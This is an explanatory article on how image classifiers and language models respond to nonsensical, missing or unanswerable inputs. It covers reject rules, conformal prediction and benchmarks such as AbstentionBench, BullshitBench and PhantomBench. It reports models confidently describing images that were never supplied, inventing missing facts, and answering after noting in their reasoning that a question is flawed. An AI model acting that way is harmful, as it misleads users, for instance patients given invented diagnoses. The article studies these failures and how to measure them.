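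The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. It applies more directly to models whose inputs have no limit, such as one that receives a reading of a billion degrees from a faulty temperature sensor. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, the radial basis function network, instead gives all labels nearly equal probabilities far from its training data. They trained ordinary networks to give all labels equal probabilities on noise images. Confidence remained high at some nearby points, so they searched around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of pictures, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

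Meaningless inputs can also come from real photographs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, repeatedly removed the pixels a network needed least, until only 5% of each picture remained. One network, trained on whole pictures of animals and vehicles, labelled 92.5% of pictures correctly both before and after the removal, and its average confidence rose slightly. Four people shown such remnants identified them correctly 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for whole pictures.

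Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a label in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. In a larger collection of photographs, patches of sky were enough for a network to choose the label "traffic light", and the plate and table were enough for "pizza". New networks trained only on remnants, pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels, were about as accurate on similar remnants as ordinary networks were on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues concluded that the remnants contain real statistical patterns. That conclusion may be too strong, because the search kept the pixels that best supported a network's own prediction, so the positions of those pixels could help reveal the label. Even so, the original networks labelled the remnants with high confidence.

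In MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter called overinterpretation "a dataset problem". If a pattern in the sky predicts traffic lights in both the training and test pictures, a network will score higher on an accuracy test by using it. Ensembles helped somewhat, because when one network could confidently classify an image from its remaining pixels, another usually could not. Randomly blanking pixels during training and testing also helped.

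These studies tested image classifiers from the 2010s. The proof by Hein and colleagues does not cover the transformers behind most current language models, because their calculations do not divide the input space into regions where the output changes at a constant rate. But models still give confident answers about missing or meaningless images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing pictures with no sign of doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. With extra instructions of a kind developers often use in tests, most of the models did so in 90% to 100% of cases.

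When researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not provided, it reported diseases more often than a normal result or no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A failed upload would also leave the model without an image. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

Mirages also resemble overinterpretation. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. Although it was never given an X-ray, it scored higher than the leading models and, on average, more than 10% higher than radiologists. A high score on such a test therefore does not show that a model would notice a missing image.

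### Chow's rule

Even with reliable probabilities, a designer has to decide how confident a model must be before it answers. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1957 and analysed its consequences in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule depends on how harmful errors are compared with abstentions.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 10 and an abstention costs 1. If the best available answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 10(1 − p) on average. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when

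10(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.9.

The system should therefore answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for an error. If the penalty for an error is only five times the penalty for abstaining, the threshold falls to 80%. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the system should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

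The system only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is the best one only if the probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each label when they contain errors.

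Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 10, abstaining a loss of 1, and a correct answer no loss. A classifier that labels a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" with 95% confidence should answer under Chow's rule, because its expected loss from answering, by its own estimate, is only 0.5. The label is wrong, however, so the actual loss is 10.

### The trade between coverage and error

A classifier that may abstain performs selective classification. Raising its threshold for answering usually lowers the share of answers that are wrong, but also lowers coverage, the share of inputs it answers. The invented figures below are for a well-calibrated classifier and 1,000 ordinary inputs, with the same costs as before.

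| Answer only above | Answered (coverage) | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (always answer) | 1,000 (100%) | 85 | 8.5% | 850 |
| 70% | 900 (90%) | 45 | 5.0% | 550 |
| 90% | 750 (75%) | 15 | 2.0% | 400 |
| 99% | 500 (50%) | 2 | 0.4% | 520 |

With a penalty of 10 for each error and 1 for each abstention, the 90% threshold gives the lowest total, as Chow's rule predicts: 150 for 15 errors plus 250 for 250 abstentions. A stricter threshold avoids 13 more errors but adds 250 abstentions.

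Now suppose the classifier also receives 20 photographs of aeroplanes and labels each one "cat" or "dog" with 95% confidence. At the 90% threshold, 35 of its 770 answers are now wrong, so the error rate more than doubles to 4.5% and the cost rises to 600. The 99% threshold would have a lower cost, 540. But the confidence scores alone would not reveal this, because 20 more answers at 95% look like 20 more clear photographs.

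Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for abstaining. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably tell which label fits the input, as with a blurred picture that might show either of two animals. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training examples, for instance because of a broken sensor. Engineers can handle novelty by adding a separate filter in front of an existing classifier, without changing the classifier. But the filter has no access to the classifier's confidence, so it normally misses ambiguity. A rule based on confidence catches ambiguity, but how well it works depends on the quality of the confidence scores.

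### Conformal prediction

A system can return a set of possible answers instead of choosing between one answer and none. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains a simple version that works with any trained classifier.

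First, the developer sets aside a calibration set, for example 500 labelled pictures not used in training. Each picture's score is one minus the probability the classifier gave to its correct label, so a high score means the classifier did badly.

The developer then sorts the 500 scores and chooses a cut-off. For sets that contain the right label at least 90% of the time, the cut-off is the score in position 0.9 × 501, rounded up, which is the 451st. Suppose that score is 0.8.

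For a new picture, the system then returns every label with a score of at most 0.8, meaning a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier gives "squirrel" 93%, the set contains only "squirrel". If it gives "squirrel" 48%, "marmot" 31% and "fox" 12%, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it falls within the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%, and in that case the set includes the correct label. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but a bad classifier will need larger sets to reach 90%, and these may be too large to be useful.

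The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but coverage can fall well below it for some groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) tested the method on pictures of seven skin conditions. The prediction sets met the target overall, but they contained the right label more often than the target for common moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

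The guarantee also does not carry over to sets with a single label. Suppose a two-label system meets its 90% target by returning both labels for 40% of inputs and one label for the rest. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so the errors, which make up 10% of all inputs, fall among the 60% that get a single label, and one in six of those is wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) worked out the correct error rate for single answers with two labels in *Classification with Reject Option*. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ordinary selective classification when the aim is to choose the more accurate answers, because conformal prediction does not let the developer control the error rate among single answers.

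Conformal prediction can also return an empty set. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat this as novelty rejection, since the input fits no label, and a set with both labels as ambiguity rejection. Whether a nonsensical input gets an empty set depends on the score. In the simple version with a cut-off of 0.8, a cat-or-dog classifier never returns an empty set, because one label always has at least 50%. If it gives an aeroplane 95% for "cat", it returns the set "cat". A score based on distance from known examples could produce an empty set for an aeroplane, but such a score has the same weaknesses as other anomaly scores.

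The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration set, or at least to be exchangeable with it, meaning that every order of the combined examples is equally probable. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five models for predicting kidney disease met a 90% target on patients from the original data. On a different group of patients, all five models' prediction sets contained the right answer only 21% to 25% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee also failed on tissue images from other clinics, but held again after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from those clinics.

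Recalibration cannot help with an input that has no right answer. The guarantee covers how often the set will contain the right label, but neither "cat" nor "dog" is right for a photograph of an aeroplane, so any set of those labels is wrong. Even if meaningless inputs were as common in the calibration data as in use, a 90% guarantee could hold if they made up less than a tenth of all inputs and the system failed on every one of them.

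### After an abstention

An abstention leaves the case undecided, so a designer also has to plan what happens next. The usual choices are to hand the case to a person, put the system in a safe state or ask for more data.

Handing declined cases to a person works if there are few of them and the person has the time and information to judge them. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and declines 5%, people must review 500. At five minutes each, that takes almost 42 hours, more than five people can do in an eight-hour day. The reviewer also needs to see the original input. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, warn that whoever checks a radiology report or an invoice often has only the model's output. If that output describes a scan that never arrived, the checker has no reason to look further. People can also miss nonsense, as the Moses illusion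 shows.

A safe state is one in which the system can do no harm, such as a stopped machine or a disabled function. The revised MCAS disables itself when its sensors disagree, and the pilots can fly without it. A factory robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. The system must also shut down no more than the problem requires. In the British air traffic failure of 2023, one flight plan stopped the processing of all the others.

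Asking for more information is useful when an input leaves something out. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country, so a program can ask which one the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the questions in one collection of Google searches were similarly ambiguous. But users may not know the missing detail, or may give up if the program asks too many questions. The program also has to notice that something is missing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which the best model, a version of GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old, recognised ambiguous questions with only 57% accuracy, where guessing would have given 50%.

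A system that asks for more data has to ask for the right kind, because more data of the same kind may not help. Suppose a thermometer reads either correctly or exactly 15 degrees too high, in a room whose usual temperature nobody knows. A million more readings from it would not show which is the case, but one reading from a reliable thermometer would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that such uncertainty exists. It is not randomness, and no amount of data from the usual source removes it, but a single observation of another kind can.

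More data can't make a question answerable if the question rests on a category mistake. If someone asks how much Tuesday weighs, the useful response is to explain that days have no weight, not to ask which Tuesday they mean.

### Uncertain answers and questions without answers

A system is uncertain when it does not know which answer is right. When an input makes no sense for the task, none of the available answers is right. A system can face either problem without the other. The question "Will this coin land heads?" makes sense, even though the best forecast is 50%. A system can also be certain that "How much does Tuesday weigh?" has no answer.

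The difference can be written as a product. The probability that a given answer is right equals

P(one of the available answers is right) × P(this answer is right, given that one of them is).

A classifier's softmax output estimates only the second factor, the probability that the answer is right if a right answer exists. For the aeroplane, this might be 95%, but the product is zero because there is no right answer and the first factor is therefore zero. Chow's rule needs the product. If a fifth of all inputs with 95% confidence were meaningless, the chance of being right would be 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, and the system should abstain on all of them at a threshold of 90%. Ensembles and calibration improve the estimate of the second factor, and conformal prediction uses it to produce a set of answers. But comparing the available answers more accurately does not reveal when all of them are wrong.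 Out-of-distribution scores are sometimes used as a substitute for the first factor, but an input can be unfamiliar and still have a right answer, or familiar and have none.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to train the missing judgement directly, for models that answer questions about images. They trace mirages to the way such models learn. Many questions can be answered from their wording alone: on the ten subjects in their study, at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. The advantage that a model gains in training from using the image is at most

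H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image),

where H is the entropy that remains once the items after the bar are known. If the question almost settles the answer, this difference is small, and a model that ignores the image does nearly as well as one that uses it. And because ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, training never penalises an answer to one.

One method first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question four times: with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model must answer in the first case and decline in the other three. It abstains when the image does not support the question, however likely a guess is to be right.

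The researchers tested 15 versions of ten models on 1,000 new questions. The models gave mirage answers to 45–88% of the blank and wrong images before training, and to 3–18% afterwards. Teaching the models to refuse in general did not have this effect; the training had to include mismatched images. Some models also began to decline valid images. Across four training runs of the same model, the rate of these false abstentions ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

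After training, the models no longer invented answers for blank images. The remaining failures were mostly on incorrect images of the expected type, such as a chest X-ray from another patient. These were also the hardest for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images.

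## How language models respond to nonsensical and unanswerable questions

A language model writes free text, so it can always reply that a question has no answer, unlike a classifier that can only label a photograph "cat" or "dog" even when it shows neither animal. Three sets of test questions published in 2025 and 2026 show how often language models give that reply.

### Questions that should get no definite answer

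Suppose a dog owner asks a chatbot, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given. At that rate, a 10-kilogram dog would get 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog would get 150, so the chatbot should ask for the weight rather than guess it and risk tripling the dose.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, tests whether 20 language models abstain from answering when they should. The researchers shortlisted 82 existing collections of questions and kept the 17 in which a model should sometimes abstain. They made three more from standard maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question. For example, a problem about a woman who buys three boxes of twelve eggs and breaks five would become "How many eggs does she have left?" The 20 collections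 contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison.

The researchers sorted the unanswerable questions by the reason for abstaining. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "How many left-handed people have ever lived?" |
| The question has a false premise | "How old is the present king of France?" |
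| The answer may have changed since training | "Who is the world chess champion?" |
| The answer depends on personal views | "Is Rome nicer than Paris?" |
| The background lacks a necessary detail | A word problem that gives the price of an apple but not the number of apples |
| The user's intention is unclear | "How far is it to Springfield?" |

Most of these questions make sense. The one about left-handed people, for example, is clear, although nobody can answer it. AbstentionBench therefore covers much more than nonsense, and a model can do well on one row of the table and badly on another.

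Models abstained almost every time on one collection of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on a collection of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, though no model came first on every collection. Models had the most trouble with questions that had missing details, false premises or no agreed answer.

More accurate models did not always abstain more often. Models that solved more of the complete maths problems also abstained more often on the shortened, incomplete ones, but on questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less often.

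The researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer, even if it answered part of the question or only added caveats. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies by this definition and matched human judgments on 88% of a sample. If it misclassified 12% of abstentions and 12% of other replies, a model that abstained on 90% of questions would score about 80%, and one that abstained on 10% would score about 20%, so models would look more alike than they are. But the errors cannot have been spread evenly over the questions, because some measured abstention rates were close to zero and others close to 100%.

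When given a standing instruction that described when to abstain, the models abstained more often than they did by default, with little increase in the share of abstentions that were wrong. All the models, which include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, are several generations old, so the scores do not describe current assistants.

### Questions that only sound expert

The questions in BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, are closer to pure nonsense. One concerns the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a company board's resolution. Fiduciary duties oblige directors to act in the company's interest, but they have no intensity that anyone could measure paragraph by paragraph, so the question is a category mistake phrased in legal vocabulary.

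*BullshitBench v2* (Gostev, 2026) has 100 questions, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev wrote them using 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it does not belong. Three models from different developers (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply. A reply gets 2 for clearly rejecting the premise, 1 for partially challenging it, and 0 for accepting the nonsense. Its final score is the average of the three grades.

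In spring 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported results for 88 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (several agents together) | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
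| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 2% |

Anthropic's lead was recent. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Arena's figures are consistent with this. Claude Opus 4.1 pushed back clearly on 43% of the questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so on 79%. OpenAI's models improved more slowly, from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than the Google model in the table.

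These models all improved at other tasks over the same period, so general progress does not guarantee that a model gets better at recognising nonsense. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability directly. The jump between two generations of Claude fits that conclusion but does not show which change in training caused it.

Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to BullshitBench in May 2026. It pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On his older set of 55 questions, it pushed back clearly on only 8 (15%). BullshitBench scores therefore depend heavily on which nonsense the questions contain, and do not measure how often a model rejects nonsense in general. On a copy of the project's leaderboard from late September 2026, the leading models score 95%.

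### Noticing nonsense and refusing to answer

Gemini 2.0 Flash replied to the question about fiduciary intensity that this was not a standard legal term, but then proposed a definition and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the reply a zero, the same grade as a reply that did not mention any problem with the question.

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the test confuses noticing that a question is nonsensical with refusing to go along with it. Its example is a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, which the judges are instructed to score as zero. Yet some charts of the results are titled "Detection Rate", which suggests that they show what models notice.

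The critique analyses 8,000 replies. A program searched the 3,242 replies with the lowest grade for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. This is a rough estimate because no person checked the replies. The same phrases appeared in only about a third of the replies with clear pushback, so the search misses many ways of rejecting a question, and the true share could be well above 6%.

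The effect on the ranking is small, at least with the 6% estimate. If those 194 replies had received a 1 instead of a 0, the average score would have risen from 0.627 to 0.677 for Google's models, from 0.769 to 0.782 for OpenAI's, and from 1.352 to 1.364 for Anthropic's. The critics are right about what the test measures, but the replies they found do not explain the gap between developers.

There is also a good case for grading what the user receives. If a patient asks about an invented medical concept and the model remarks that the term is unusual but then supplies a detailed treatment plan, the patient may follow the plan. Even according to the critique, noticing a problem without correcting the user can be as bad for safety as missing it. BullshitBench grades the response, so a low grade does not show whether the model failed to detect the problem or detected it and responded badly.

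The grades are somewhat uncertain. Arena puts agreement between the judges at roughly 80%, but by the critique's stricter count, at least one judge differed on 30% of replies. The critique also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.664, just below the 0.667 that researchers customarily require even for tentative conclusions. It rose to 0.796 when neighbouring grades counted as a smaller disagreement than opposite ones. One cause of the disagreement is that Gemini gave the middle grade to only 5% of replies, while Claude gave it to 22% and GPT-5.2 to 19%.

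The critique checked whether Claude, one of the three judges, favoured Anthropic's models, and found that it graded them slightly lower than the other two judges did. The GPT judge graded OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the others did. In a companion essay, *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, the critic discloses using Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the top-ranked models, for the analysis. The data and scripts are public, so others can check the figures.

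Disagreements of this size could hardly account for the gap between 48% and 91%. They matter more near the top of the table, where a difference of four percentage points is a difference of four replies.

### False alarms on valid questions

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a program that answered "This question makes no sense" to everything would get a perfect score. The test measures how often a model fails to recognise nonsense, but not how often it wrongly rejects a sensible question.

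The lack of valid questions also allows shortcuts. The companion essay cites a question about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases. The pylorus is the opening between the stomach and the intestine, and the word rarely appears near "database". A model could reject the question because its words come from unrelated fields, without working out what is wrong with it. Gostev has published the questions, so a developer could train a model on them or on others in the same style. The published results don't show that any developer has done so, but a rise from 91% to 95% on public questions is weak evidence of a broader improvement.

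Copying Claude's replies does not seem to be enough. According to Anthropic, three developers had trained models on large numbers of conversations with Claude. In the critique, models from these developers scored 0.646 on average, against 0.656 for models with no known connection to Claude.

A system that rejected questions because they combined words oddly would also reject valid ones. For example, a programmer may ask how a parent should reap its zombie children. In Unix-like operating systems, a zombie is a finished program whose entry remains in the system's records, and the parent is the program that started it. The parent "reaps" the zombie by collecting its final status. A fair test would pair questions like this one with nonsensical questions in the same style, so that a system could not tell them apart by wording alone.

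AbstentionBench includes answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models were usually right when they abstained, so the researchers concentrated on failures to abstain. But a model that seldom abstains has few chances to abstain wrongly. A developer who trains a model to push back on 95% of nonsense needs to measure again how often it rejects sensible questions.

### Terms that do not exist

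A third test uses invented terms and names. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 of them with a program that recombines parts of real ones. For example, the program joined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the new word to get "entermolecule chemistry". It made names of events and other things by adding a specific phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

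Some combinations turned out to be real. The researchers searched for each one in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded the 28% that appeared there. A term can be in use without appearing in the collection, and a later web search on part of the set suggested that 4.6% of the remaining concepts exist. Removing these did not change the findings.

An invented term is not necessarily nonsensical. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of the test items, sounds like a skin reaction to a drug, and a doctor could use such a phrase. But someone who asks when the term originated assumes that it is already in use, so the question has a false premise.

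The researchers asked 23 models whether the invented concepts existed and, in separate questions, about their meaning, date or place. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, classified each reply as abstaining or not. The table gives the percentage of replies that treated an invented term as real instead of abstaining.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where did it start? |
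|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest of these models, accepted invented terms 6% of the time when asked whether they existed and 42% of the time when asked what they meant. The model evidently had enough information to doubt many of these terms, but it often failed to use that information when a question assumed the terms were real. People show a similar gap in the Moses illusion.

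Models also made up more answers to questions about a term's uses, the origin of its name or its relation to other terms than to questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that open questions allow a wider range of plausible answers.

A question about an attached picture similarly assumes that the picture exists, and the models that Asadi and colleagues tested often answered as if it did.

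Specialist training did not reliably help. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, treated invented medical terms as real 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model. But a biomedical version of Mistral did worse than the original (76% against 67%), and so did a legal version on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

Abstentions can still contain false statements. Of the 64 abstentions the researchers read, 11 (17%) included incorrect or invented facts about something related. For example, when asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B responded that no such event was well documented, but then described an incident in Atlanta that the researchers marked as invented.

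Chatbots that search the web often do better, because a search for an invented term finds nothing. Jung and Gonen tested the models without search. They point out that some organisations cannot allow searches for privacy or security reasons, and that searching for a rare real term may return a few pages but still not enable the model to explain it correctly.

### Invented concepts and rare ones

Jung and Gonen also asked eight of the models about real concepts, some rare (no more than 15 appearances in the document collection) and some common (at least 500). For each combination of model, question type and kind of concept, they compared how often the model abstained on invented concepts and on real ones. The correlation between the two rates was 0.777 for rare concepts and 0.306 for common ones, where 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell exactly together.

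Abstentions on invented and rare concepts were also worded similarly, with nearly the same proportions expressing uncertainty, suggesting a different term or requesting context. For common concepts, models more often treated them as real and declined only to give a requested detail, such as a date.

This makes invented concepts a practical substitute for rare ones in tests. Checking thousands of answers about obscure diseases is hard, but any definite answer about a disease that does not exist must be wrong. A hospital could use invented terms to estimate how readily a model will explain a term that rarely appeared in its training data. However, the correlation concerns how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong about rare concepts, and a model that answers a question about a rare disease may be correct.

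The result also suggests that models partly confuse things that do not exist with things that seldom appeared in training. A model should reject a question that assumes something nonexistent, but it only needs to be cautious when the subject was rare in its training data. Anomaly detectors have the same difficulty with valid but unfamiliar inputs.

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B invented answers least often of the six models that took the full test, but all three were also among those more likely to decline questions about well-known concepts. Some of their apparent skill may therefore be a general reluctance to answer.

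### Does a larger model do better?

Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in how often small and large versions of Llama 3.1 abstained, averaged over all 20 collections. The versions they compared had 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

Jung and Gonen found a less regular relationship between model size and made-up answers. In the Qwen 3 family, made-up answers mostly became rarer as size grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then more common again at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the 1.7-billion version made up an answer 33% of the time, the 14-billion version 16%, and the 32-billion version 43%. Llama's 70-billion version made up meanings for invented terms 51% of the time, about twice as often as the 8-billion version.

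Arena, by contrast, reports that larger models tend to do better on BullshitBench. But the models it compares come from different developers and also differ in age and training. The trend also has large exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and scored 78%. Comparisons within one model family are better evidence about size because the models differ less in other ways, and these comparisons show no consistent benefit from size.

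A larger model knows more real terms, which should help it recognise an invented one, but it may also be more likely to answer questions of every kind. The smaller Llama's tendency to decline questions about common concepts fits this explanation. Jung and Gonen did not ask the larger Llama about real concepts, however, so their results cannot confirm it.

### Does more reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to detect a missing number or a meaningless term. Researchers can examine whether it does so by comparing models with and without reasoning training, and by comparing shorter and longer reasoning by the same model.

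In the first comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tested two reasoning models against the ordinary models they were trained from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, which such training focuses on, although the reasoning models solved more of the answerable problems. When a problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up. They expressed doubt more often in their written steps than in their final answers, which stayed definite.

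The researchers then varied how long one of these models, s1.1, could reason, forcing it to answer after a set limit of between 512 and 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). With longer reasoning, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its rate of abstention did not improve on one collection of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model followed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

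On BullshitBench, the effect of enabling or increasing reasoning varied by developer. The *Methodology Critique* compared 25 models at different reasoning settings. More reasoning raised the scores of 8, lowered those of 11 and made no significant difference to the other 6. On a scale from 0 to 2, average scores rose by 0.04 for Anthropic's models and fell by 0.09 for OpenAI's, 0.10 for Google's and 0.27 for Moonshot's.

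The critique attributes much of this to reply length. The judges have to assess whether the answer dominates the pushback, so a long, helpful reply can outweigh its own warning. With reasoning, Claude's replies became 47 characters shorter on average, while those of other models became 155 characters longer. Across all pairs, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379, so the change in length statistically accounts for only about 14% (0.379²) of the variation in score changes.

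One of the critique's own examples shows that length alone does not explain the grades. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro told a user that an invented legal quantity was zero and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question magnificent, offered an answer from psychology and signalling theory, and got no marks. The critique describes the second reply as showing a deeper understanding of the problem, but the lower grade seems fair whatever the reply's length, because opening with such praise encourages the user to believe the quantity exists.

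PhantomBench gives the most favourable result for longer reasoning. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B explained the meaning of invented terms 55% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium setting. For questions about where a term started, the rate fell from 73% to 44%. However, Jung and Gonen could count only finished replies, and at the medium setting the model often ran past the length limit. If harder terms led to longer replies, leaving out the unfinished ones would make the medium setting look better than it was.

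They also report that reasoning models invented answers more often than non-reasoning models, which is consistent with the AbstentionBench results. This comparison is weaker than Kirichenko and colleagues' because the two groups of models were not matched pairs and differed in other ways.

Some of the conflict comes from differences in grading. Under AbstentionBench's grading, a partial answer with suitable caveats can count as an abstention, whereas a reply that questions a term and then builds an answer on it can score zero on BullshitBench. A model whose reasoning adds both a caveat and a longer answer could therefore do better on AbstentionBench and worse on BullshitBench. Grading cannot explain the 24% fall on AbstentionBench, though, because its more lenient definition should have favoured such replies.

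The models' ages and training probably matter more. The two reasoning models behind the 24% figure date from early 2025, and their developers made them by training ordinary models further on maths, science and similar problems with definite answers. By spring 2026, on the same questions with the same judges, longer reasoning slightly helped one developer's models and harmed other developers' models. Longer reasoning does not by itself make a model more or less likely to reject a bad question.

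## Noticing a problem and saying so: why models answer anyway

A model that explains an invented term may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. If the model missed the problem because it lacks the relevant facts, it needs more knowledge or a way to look things up. If it did detect the problem, it needs training or instructions that make it act on what it found.

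Suppose a user asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so the question has no true answer. A model might answer anyway because it never learned that the two are the same drug. It might have learned the fact but not used it, much as people who know the story of Noah often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Or its internal calculations might have reflected the conflict without changing the reply.

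The reply looks the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence. They can ask the model about the fact separately, but this tests only the first explanation. They can also read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, or look inside the network for a signal that differs between sound and faulty questions. That signal might have no effect on the reply, so the best test is to alter it and see whether the reply changes. When researchers say that a model "noticed" a problem, they mean that its reasoning or internal values contain information about the problem, not that the model is aware of anything.

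### Problems named in the reasoning and then ignored

In one faulty maths problem, the task is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call, but the problem gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. A reasoning model often writes that the earlier rate is missing, then assumes one and states an exact price.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, measured how often Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, notices a problem with a question but answers anyway. They gave it 404 unanswerable questions about maths, history and science. For nearly four in five questions, its written reasoning identified something missing, ambiguous or inconsistent. It still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those, or about a third of all 404. It failed on 53% of the questions overall, so nearly two thirds of its failures came after it had written down the problem.

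*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined five reasoning models on 1,000 maths problems that lacked a key fact or had some other flaw. The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The paper describes two kinds of failure. In a "hallucinated answer", the model invents the missing detail and uses it to solve the problem. In "cognitive fixation", it goes over the same difficulty until it reaches the length limit. One model, for example, kept returning to the symbol ⊗, which the problem never defined. In a later test, the weakest of the five models abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 28% and reached the length limit on 55%.

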